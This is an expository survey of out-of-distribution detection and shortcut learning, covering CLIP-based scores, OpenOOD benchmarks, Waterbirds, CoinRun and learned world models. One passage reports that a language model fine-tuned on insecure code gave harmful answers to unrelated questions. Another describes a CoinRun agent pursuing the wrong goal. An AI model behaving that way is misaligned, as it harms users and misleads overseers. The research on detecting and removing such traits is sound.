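MCM(x) = max_y e^(cos(z, t_y)/τ) / Σ_j e^(cos(z, t_j)/τ)

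Here z is the image's vector, t_y is the text vector for class y, and τ is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences between similarities.

Suppose the classes are cow and camel and τ is 0.01. A cow with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 scores above 0.999. A strange image with similarities of 0.10 and 0.00 also scores above 0.999, although it matches neither description well. The softmax of an ordinary classifier failed in the same way on the first goat.

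*Revisiting Logit Distributions* also applies LogitGap to CLIP, and proves that LogitGap detects at least as well as maximum concept matching when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998. Bitterwolf and colleagues use no temperature scaling, which is the same as a temperature of 1, so the proof does not cover their version.

Some detectors also give CLIP the names of things outside the user's classes. A photo of a goat with similarities of 0.24 to "cow" and 0.21 to "camel" scores 0.95. If the list also includes "goat", with a similarity of 0.32, the probability of "cow" falls to 0.0003. The added names have to be well chosen, because a name like "ox" could take probability away from real cows.

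### Scoring the parts of an object

The detectors described so far mostly score the whole image. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this hides small differences, such as an unusual wing on a bird. Scoring small patches separately keeps those differences but adds noise, and it cannot detect when familiar parts are arranged wrongly. Their detector, CoOD, scores named parts of an object and then checks how they fit together.

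A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as a cow's head and legs. CoOD uses CLIP to locate each part, blurs everything else and compares the result with the part's name. The component shift score is

CSS(x) = max_y P(y|x) × (1/n_y) Σ_p P(p|x_p)

where n_y is the number of parts listed for class y and x_p is the image with everything but part p blurred. Suppose the whole image gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. If the parts average 0.8, the score is 0.72. If a goat's head and horns pull that average down to 0.5, the score is 0.45, although the probability for the whole image has not changed.

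The compositional consistency score (CCS) measures how closely the arrangement of an input's parts matches that in training images. CoOD selects a few patches from each part and matches them to patches in a small set of training images. It then finds the shift, rotation, scaling or shearing that best lines up their positions. Each matched pair contributes its similarity multiplied by e^(−d²), where d is the remaining distance between the two positions, so a pair one unit apart keeps 37% of its similarity. The final score is CSS plus a weighted CCS, and low values indicate an OOD input.

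Liu and colleagues tested this on generated images of objects with a part mounted in an impossible position. CoOD had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for maximum concept matching. At the usual threshold, CoOD still accepted 46% of the impossible objects. On real photographs of classes with similar parts in different arrangements, CoOD's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for maximum concept matching. The full method processes 1.5 images per second, while maximum concept matching processes 89.

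Of the detectors here, CoOD most directly targets familiar parts in new combinations, but it checks only combinations within one object. It could flag a cow with its legs attached to its back. For a cow on sand, it suppresses the background and finds the cow's parts in their usual places, so it has no basis for flagging the image, even if a classifier that relies on the sand labels it "camel".

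## What benchmark experiments show about detectors

It is easy to invent an input that makes any one of these detectors fail, and nearly as easy to invent one that makes it succeed, so benchmarks run every detector on the same thousands of real photographs.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark combines a trained classifier, new images from the classes it was trained on, and several collections of images from other classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) assembled four such benchmarks and tested about 40 methods on them. The largest uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier is trained on 1.2 million of them, and 45,000 others serve as the test images from the same classes.

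The OOD images form two groups. The near-OOD group has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories (SSB-hard) and 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand (NINCO). The far-OOD group has images of plants from iNaturalist, images of textures, and photographs from Open Images. For each detector, Zhang and colleagues compute the AUROC on each collection and average the results within each group. The choice of threshold doesn't affect a detector's AUROC.

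For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, "near-OOD" images show other objects and "far-OOD" images show digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that division, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD collections by how well existing detectors did on them. The lower near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of the sorting, and they don't show that images are hard to detect because they resemble the known classes.

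### No detector wins throughout

These are the AUROCs of seven detectors from the previous section:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
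| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark. The nearest-neighbor detector is the best of the seven on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, but it beats only Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet's near-OOD images. ASH is the worst on the same CIFAR-10 images and the best on the ImageNet ones. It improves on the 2016 baseline, the maximum softmax probability, by more than 0.10 on ImageNet's far-OOD images but by only about 0.02 on its near-OOD images. Combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that mixes distorted copies of each image, gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.82.

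Outlier exposure helped when the training outliers resembled the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its outliers resembled one of the two near-OOD collections, and it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.88, while no method without outliers exceeded 0.81. On far-OOD images it reached only 0.81, compared with 0.88 for a network trained without outliers that also learned to predict how far an image was rotated.

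Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the 1,000 classes to the familiar images. By convention, a detector should accept all of these. The near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the maximum softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are likely to flag a known object when only the style or quality of the picture has changed. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so some of the flags that count as errors in this test would be useful warnings.

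### The same detector on another classifier

A detector's score also depends on the network it is attached to. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an average AUROC of 0.89 for ASH over the five ImageNet OOD collections when the classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average of 0.45 for ASH, which is worse than guessing, on the same collections with a Swin-T, a transformer. The maximum softmax probability averages 0.82 on both networks. The 2026 paper's own detector has the lowest average FPR95 on the Swin-T, 39%, but accepts 70% of the images in SSB-hard.

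Networks with the same architecture and training images can still differ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Some recipes, for example, distorted or blended the training images, and others used images altered to fool the network. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets.

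Several earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are better at detection. In this comparison, that held only up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point (1 would mean that the two always rise together) and −0.08 beyond it. A correlation so close to zero mainly shows that accuracy is a poor guide to detection among the better classifiers, though Krumpl and colleagues describe the result as a decline.

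Krumpl and colleagues also found that the category of OOD image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than the network or the detector did alone. ASH, ReAct and a similar method called SCALE all had their best or nearly best results on the standard ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop detectors. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. They therefore want benchmarks to test each detector on many networks. Their main experiment used only one architecture, though a preliminary check on transformers gave similar results.

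One benchmark of 21 OOD detectors also tested how well each detector's score separates a network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.85. GRAM, which checks how strongly pairs of features are active together, ranked second at OOD detection but scored 0.50 on this test, no better than guessing. A classifier that labels a cow on sand "camel" is making a mistake on a known class, so a detector's high rank on an OOD benchmark is no evidence that it will flag the error.

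### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different source than the familiar ones, so a detector may do well by picking up differences in how the photographs were collected. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using mislabeled images from ImageNet's own validation set. One photograph labeled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the 1,000 classes. Annotators confirmed 655 such images, with labels from 522 classes.

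With the strong classifier EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each collection, FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist's plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. The AUROC on the new images was 0.84, which looks much better, even though the detector missed about two-thirds of them at the FPR95 threshold. These images are probably harder to detect than most new objects, since each had already passed a human check as a member of a known class.

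Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that compare images with text, as CLIP does. When the best of these had only the 1,000 class names, it accepted 72% of the new images. Adding about 20 names of similar things for each class, suggested by a language model, reduced this to 51%, the lowest figure for any realistic method. Adding the true names of the 522 new classes reduced it to 6%, so the model could distinguish nearly all the new images from known classes, but only when it was given the names of the new classes.

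Detectors developed for photographs may also fail on other data. *MOOD* (2026) covers 17 detectors in 264 settings where models predict the properties of materials and concludes that existing detectors largely do not transfer.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and larger networks cannot fix these failures. A detector that uses logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, while one that uses features measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and they ran experiments to show how much the two quantities can differ from that probability.

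In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It didn't need to distinguish cats from dogs to do this, and its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. When the researchers used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

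Larger networks also made such errors. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD collections, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for three other logit-based scores. The largest model, a DINOv2 version pretrained on internet-scale data, did better, but with the maximum softmax probability it still accepted 45% to 56% of the OOD images, depending on the collection.

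Uncertainty about the label can also be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used label uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from images from new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Similar failures occurred in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 83% to 88% of examples from a question-answering dataset, and at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. The caption result is weaker evidence because those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so by the usual convention a detector should accept them.

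To estimate how much of the error comes from the network rather than the detector, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from OOD ones, using the network's features and the true labels. They call it an oracle because no real detector has those labels. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 on the hardest of the three collections. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, arguing that the features do not distinguish the images. That is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

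Much of the remaining error came from features that didn't help distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones. On four smaller ImageNet networks, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average when the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, but they needed the OOD images to find them. In one network, the directions that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on the other two.

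The usual remedies had limits too:

- **Outlier exposure** improved detection on most collections of new classes. But it lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of classes it knew, such as corrupted pictures, because training had taught it to be unsure about many unfamiliar inputs.
- **An extra class for "anything else"** worked only for objects like the examples in it. A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often not hamsters or mice.
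- **Uncertainty about the network's weights**, which ensembles estimate from disagreement, shrinks as the training set grows. New classes do not become any less likely, so in the researchers' test detection got worse with more data.
- **Combining features and logits**, as ViM does, helped on textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere.

These experiments support the claim that the two questions differ. Detectors may still be useful, because a score can correlate with novelty without measuring it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that training on varied data generally helps.

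Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show new objects, and the detector misses 65% of them, as it did on the images from inside ImageNet. At the usual threshold it flags 530 photographs, 35 with new objects and 495 with familiar ones. A random sample of 530 would include about five new objects. If the new objects were plants like iNaturalist's, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100. A filter like this can be useful if missing a new object would do serious harm and checking the flagged photographs takes little work.

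The filter gives much less assurance about the photographs it accepts. The chance that an accepted photograph shows a new object is 0.7% with the harder images, compared with 1% before filtering, and about 0.01% with the plants. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of novelty to expect can't tell which figure applies, so the reply justifies acting on alarms better than it justifies trusting the detector when it raises none.

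### New objects on familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested OOD detection on images that share a spurious feature with the training set. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and varied the proportion of each kind that appeared on its usual background. The OOD images were scenes of water and land without birds.

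When 50% of the birds in training appeared on their usual background, so that background and bird were unrelated, the energy score had an FPR95 of 60% on these scenes. When the share was 90%, the FPR95 was 74%. The results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so this increase alone is not strong evidence. The average FPR95 on unrelated images, such as house numbers, rose more, from 19% to 51%. Learning the correlation therefore seems to have made the detector worse even at detecting images that had nothing to do with it.

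The scenes were hard to detect because the networks associated backgrounds with types of bird. On average, they labeled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird". Detectors that used the networks' features did better mainly on unrelated images. When 70% of the birds were on their usual background, one such detector, Mahalanobis distance, accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images as in-distribution, but 69% of the scenes.

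*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) made progress on this problem with a detector called SPROD. SPROD first computes the average features of each class and classifies the training images by the nearest average. The images it misclassifies are often those in which the correlation fails, so it gives them separate averages. In the cow example, cows on sand would get their own average, and the main cow average would no longer represent both groups. SPROD then reassigns each image to the closest average for its class and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest of all the averages.

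Zohrabi and colleagues compared it with 11 other detectors on five datasets where OOD images share spurious features with familiar ones. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.623 | 0.460 | 0.619 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 | 0.578 | 0.722 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.986 | 0.545 | 0.803 |
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.850 |

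On Waterbirds, nearest neighbors does almost as well as SPROD, so much of the improvement there comes from using distances between features. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. A network that has not adapted to the correlation may keep information that fine-tuning would discard.

Detectors still largely fail on CelebA. The classifier predicts whether a person has gray hair, most of the gray-haired people in training are men, and the OOD images are bald men. SPROD still accepts 94% of these images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC below 0.5, so it tends to rank bald men as more likely to be in-distribution than the faces that actually are.

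All these tests keep the familiar background and remove the familiar object, as in a photo of a goat on grass. A photo of a cow on sand does the reverse, keeping the familiar object and changing the background. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a classifier biased by a spurious feature may be more confident about a new object on a familiar background than about a known object on a rare one. A detector based on confidence would then flag the cow and accept the goat, and the benchmark would count both as errors.

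Some newer detectors use context more directly. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that many OOD images have backgrounds much like those of familiar images, so it uses features of familiar backgrounds as stand-ins for OOD features. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) learns which objects appear together in the training images and handles an input differently depending on how its objects fit those patterns. This is closer to checking whether cows usually stand on sand, but the paper's full-spectrum tests still count it as correct when the detector accepts a cow on sand.

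### Novelty that the authors chose in advance

Under the formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a distribution counts as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. The desert farm does not qualify because cows on sand make up 2.5% of the training photographs. A detector's score on the benchmark therefore does not measure how well it would do on photographs from the farm.

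Even for new classes, a benchmark measures detection only of the classes its authors picked. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared detectors on 15 collections with EVA02-L as the classifier, and seven different detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one collection. To choose the right detector, an engineer would have to know which collection future unfamiliar inputs will resemble. Averaging over all 15 doesn't solve this, since the average would change if the benchmark included more plants or more mislabeled fish. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to select detectors, notes a recurring assumption that a detector's effectiveness on a benchmark is a stable property that users can rely on in deployment. The comparisons across networks and collections are evidence against that assumption.

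Benchmark researchers also have OOD examples they can use to tune detectors before the test. Zhang and colleagues criticized earlier papers for tuning detectors on the same OOD data used to test them, and set aside images from other categories for tuning. For ImageNet, those images still come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. Someone who installs a detector without knowing what will go wrong has no such images to tune it on.

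## Experiments that remove or reverse a learned correlation

When researchers break a correlation on purpose, they know which regularity the model relied on, when it stopped holding and which answers are right. They can measure how much accuracy the model loses, and whether its confidence fell or any detector flagged the change. They have measured the loss of accuracy for images, sounds, games, routes and text, but have seldom checked for these warning signs.

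### Birds on the wrong background

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The test set breaks this correlation by showing each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way, searched for the training images in which the correlation fails, and retrained the network with more weight on them:

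| Group | Training images | Share flagged by the search | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy, retraining with true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

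After ordinary training, moving waterbirds from water to land lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points, even though the training set included 56 waterbirds on land and a network of this size eventually fits nearly all its training images. Kumar's explanation is that the network fits these 56 images differently from the rest. The rule that water means waterbird covers over a thousand images and doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. The rule gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, so the network memorizes each of them from details specific to that image. Those details don't help with a new waterbird on land, and the memorized answer is fragile because a small change to the image can remove them.

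By the end of training, the loss is close to zero for both kinds of image, so it no longer separates them. Kumar instead blurred every training image, which removed fine detail but kept coarse shapes and colors, and flagged the images whose predicted class changed. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 (37%) were real exceptions, compared with 5% in the whole training set. In retraining, the network received flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Based on the figures in the table, this raised the share of waterbirds that stood on land from 5% to about 26%.

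The blur test may detect that a network uses both the bird and the background, rather than that it has memorized the exceptions. Blurring removes much of the bird but leaves the background, so such a network could change its answer on the exceptions without having memorized any of them. The gap between near-perfect training results and 57.3% on new images fits memorization better, as does Kumar's preliminary finding that the blur test worked less well earlier in training. He used one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. He also did not test whether a changed answer would signal a failure on a new photograph, or report the network's confidence on the test images.

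### Why training favors the shortcut

When several cues predict the answer, networks tend to rely on the simplest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites classifiers that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and wolves by the snow behind them.

The 1,000 photographs of cows and camels show how this can happen. Suppose a simple classifier has one weight for the background, a signal of strength 1, and one for the animal's shape, a signal of strength 0.1. Each photograph changes each weight in proportion to the signal's strength times the error, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. At the start, every error is 0.5. The 950 common pairings raise the background weight and the 50 exceptions lower it, for a net effect of 475 − 25 = 450. All 1,000 photographs raise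 the shape weight, for a total of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50, so the background weight at first grows nine times as fast.

Now suppose the classifier reaches 95% confidence on the common pairings before it has learned much about shape. The common pairings then push the background weight in one direction by 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the exceptions push it in the other by 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so the pushes cancel. The push on the shape weight has fallen from 50 to 9.5, and half of the remaining push comes from the 50 exceptions. Similarly, the light in Kamin's experiment gained little strength once the noise predicted the shock.

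A small classifier would keep learning the shape slowly. A large network can instead memorize the exceptions, reducing its errors on them to nearly zero. This halves the push toward shape and removes the only push against the background, so the network can become increasingly confident in the background. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test images often contain the same correlation. Developers who choose a model by its average accuracy may therefore not notice that it relies on the background.

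Fine-tuning a language model can have the same result. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples all had a malicious persona in common, as well as the task. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, the harmful answers did not appear.

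Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that weight updates can't separate the features that made the task learnable from those that merely came with it. The effect of a trait shared by every example also adds up faster, because it changes the weights in the same direction each time. Over 10,000 examples, changes of size 1 in a constant direction add up to 10,000, while changes of size 1 in random directions add up to only about 100. To find the trait without labels, the researchers fine-tuned the model once and identified the strongest direction in the weight changes. They then started again while blocking changes in that direction. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. The method assumes that the unwanted trait changes the weights more, and more consistently, than the task does, so it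 could miss a weaker correlation.

### What the last layer can recover

A network that classifies animals by background may still represent the animal itself. In the first section, the classifier that used both shape and background labeled a cow on sand "camel", although the shape favored "cow" by 10 to 1. Suppose engineers keep its features and retrain only the last layer, using equal numbers of all four pairings of animal and background. Sand then favors neither animal, so the classifier assigns "cow" a probability of 10/11, or 91%.

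Deep Feature Reweighting, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender compared, works in this way but needs to know which group each image belongs to. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, a method that doesn't need group labels. MARLA gives more weight to held-out examples for which the model assigned the correct label a low probability. It then finds the directions in which the features of these examples vary most, and learns a correction to the logits along those directions only.

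On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. On a registry of heart patients, where accuracy was already 93.3%, it gained 0.9 points. The features did not change, so they must already have contained the information behind these gains. These results are indirect evidence about broken correlations, because the worst-off groups in both datasets are defined by traits such as race, age and gender, and accuracy may be lower for them just because they are rare.

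Both methods need correct labels and examples in which the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender found that choosing a model or its settings becomes unreliable when such examples are scarce in the validation data. Correcting for known groups can also harm a group that was left out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that for at least one group, leaving it off the list of groups to protect either makes the correction no better than ordinary training or allows a solution that is worse for that group.

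### Sounds with swapped backgrounds

Experimenters can closely control the background in audio because they can record an event and its surroundings separately, then mix them. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with quieter backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, and kept 16,378 clips. A classifier gets one or five labeled clips of each class, then classifies new clips. In the matched test, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the labeled clips of their class. In the mismatched test, the backgrounds change and can overlap with those of other classes.

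One simple classifier averages the features of each class's labeled clips and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest average. With five clips per class and features from CLAP, a large pretrained audio model, it was 95.3% accurate on matched backgrounds and 87.0% on mismatched ones. Across four large audio models and 11 classification methods, accuracy was 1.5 to 18.6 percentage points lower on mismatched backgrounds. When the new clips had no background, accuracy was between the matched and mismatched results, so the matched backgrounds had helped the classifiers.

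More labeled clips often made the drop in accuracy larger. With a small four-layer network, the nearest-average classifier lost 2.3 points with one clip per class and 10.8 points with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples can strengthen the reliance on backgrounds. The classifier may also have had less accuracy to lose with one clip, since it was right only 52% of the time even on matched backgrounds.

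They attribute the losses mainly to the length of the feature vectors, which changes with the background while the direction stays much the same. Their results with large models don't fit this explanation well. With CLAP, a classifier that compares only directions lost 8.7 points, and a similar one that also uses length lost 8.5. The method with the smallest losses, between 1.5 and 2.6 points, classifies all the new clips together by passing labels between neighbors.

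The researchers measured accuracy but not confidence. They found that when the backgrounds changed, the features of new clips moved away from those of the labeled clips in their class. A distance-based method might detect that movement, but nobody tested one.

### A coin in an unusual place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent can still hit the coin by accident. In the 2023 paper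 *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%, but the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues found much less misgeneralization when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the trained agent could then find it anywhere. In Waterbirds, exceptions in 5% of the training data did not prevent the shortcut. The difference may arise because the coin game generates many different levels, which makes the exceptions harder to memorize.

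The agent's training also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was high at the end of the level and did not noticeably depend on whether the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The lower estimate beyond the wall signalled that something had changed, but only after the agent had passed the coin, and the agent did not turn back.

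In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether internal signals could make such an agent ask for help before it made a mistake. Whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold set on the training levels, the agent requested an action from a second agent, which had been trained with the coin in random places. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of all the action probabilities.

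Help improved the results, but the requests came late. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training. Asking just as often but at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures, probably because some of those requests came before the mistake. A detector that learns what training observations look like and flags unusual ones did about as well as random asking when it took the agent's own features as input. Its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

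Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random asking. The system that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that received only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

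Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features may not represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that uses only those features could detect that the coin had moved, and retraining the last layer could not fix the agent. The evidence is indirect, because the features may contain a faint trace of the coin that the system did not learn to use, since asking for help at ledges already worked well enough.

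### Routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives the start and the destination, followed by the turns. On ordinary rides, nearly all the turns that the models predicted were legal. A model trained only on shortest routes can rely on the taxi always being on an efficient path. The researchers broke that regularity by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, while making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that were valid:

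| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour was probably enough to make the first model produce an invalid route. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns. If the test routes are similar in length and each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 32% of them contain at least one detour. About 31% of the routes were invalid, so nearly every route with a detour must have failed.

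Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. They found streets with impossible directions even in the random-walk model's map, and concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal features and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from these features with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for that intersection.

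They trace the model's errors to failures in tracking its position on the map. In unusual situations, the signal for the current intersection gets weaker, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The median strength of the correct signal was 360 in slips from which the model recovered, but 244 and 171 in two kinds of slip that led to illegal turns. The signal dropped most sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Long rides and distant goals both occur in training, but this combination made up only 0.1% of training states, compared with 5.4% in one of the tests.

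The weaker signal registers the violation in the sense that a quantity inside the model changes. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, the share of successful rides with detours rose from 63% to 72%, which shows that it affects performance. They knew the taxi's true position, and did not test whether a monitor without that knowledge could use the signal as an alarm. In about a quarter of illegal turns, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, so a monitor that read only the most likely position would have detected no error.

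The models trained on shortest paths had much poorer maps. Vafa and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13% and 17% of intersections, and almost no rides succeeded in their detour test. The researchers measured whether routes were valid, but not whether the models' confidence fell after a detour.

### From orbits to forces

A model can make nearly perfect predictions on one task but not on a related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

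The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for positions but not for forces. The study measured how well the predictions fit Newton's law, but not whether the model was less confident about them.

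Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to how the model received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting code, so the codes for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. They used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from accumulating. A transformer with a long context then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, while one restricted to the most recent positions learned to represent forces. The same kind of network can therefore learn either a description of the curve or the law behind it, depending on choices such as context length that have little to do with gravity.

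### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a correlation between grammar and subject matter by fine-tuning OLMo-2 language models on facts from Wikipedia, with each subject area written in its own sentence pattern (sequence of parts of speech). Facts linking a country to a place in it, for example, always appeared in one pattern. They then broke the correlation by putting facts from one area into another area's pattern.

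With the exact wording used in training, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.92 to 0.94 on facts in their usual pattern, but 0.40 to 0.51 on facts in another area's pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, dropped the most, from 0.94 to 0.40.

The models often relied more on a question's grammatical pattern than on its meaning. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with opposites, the models still gave the original answer, scoring 0.90 to 0.93. For example, a model relying on the pattern would answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" When the researchers kept the meaning but changed the pattern, the scores were only 0.53 to 0.84. Putting random words in the right grammatical slots lowered the scores to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the pattern alone was not enough.

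Models can also have this problem without such artificial training. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on reworded prompts in the usual pattern and 0.48 on those in a different pattern. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both cases. Shaib and colleagues did not test whether low confidence could have flagged the wrong answers.

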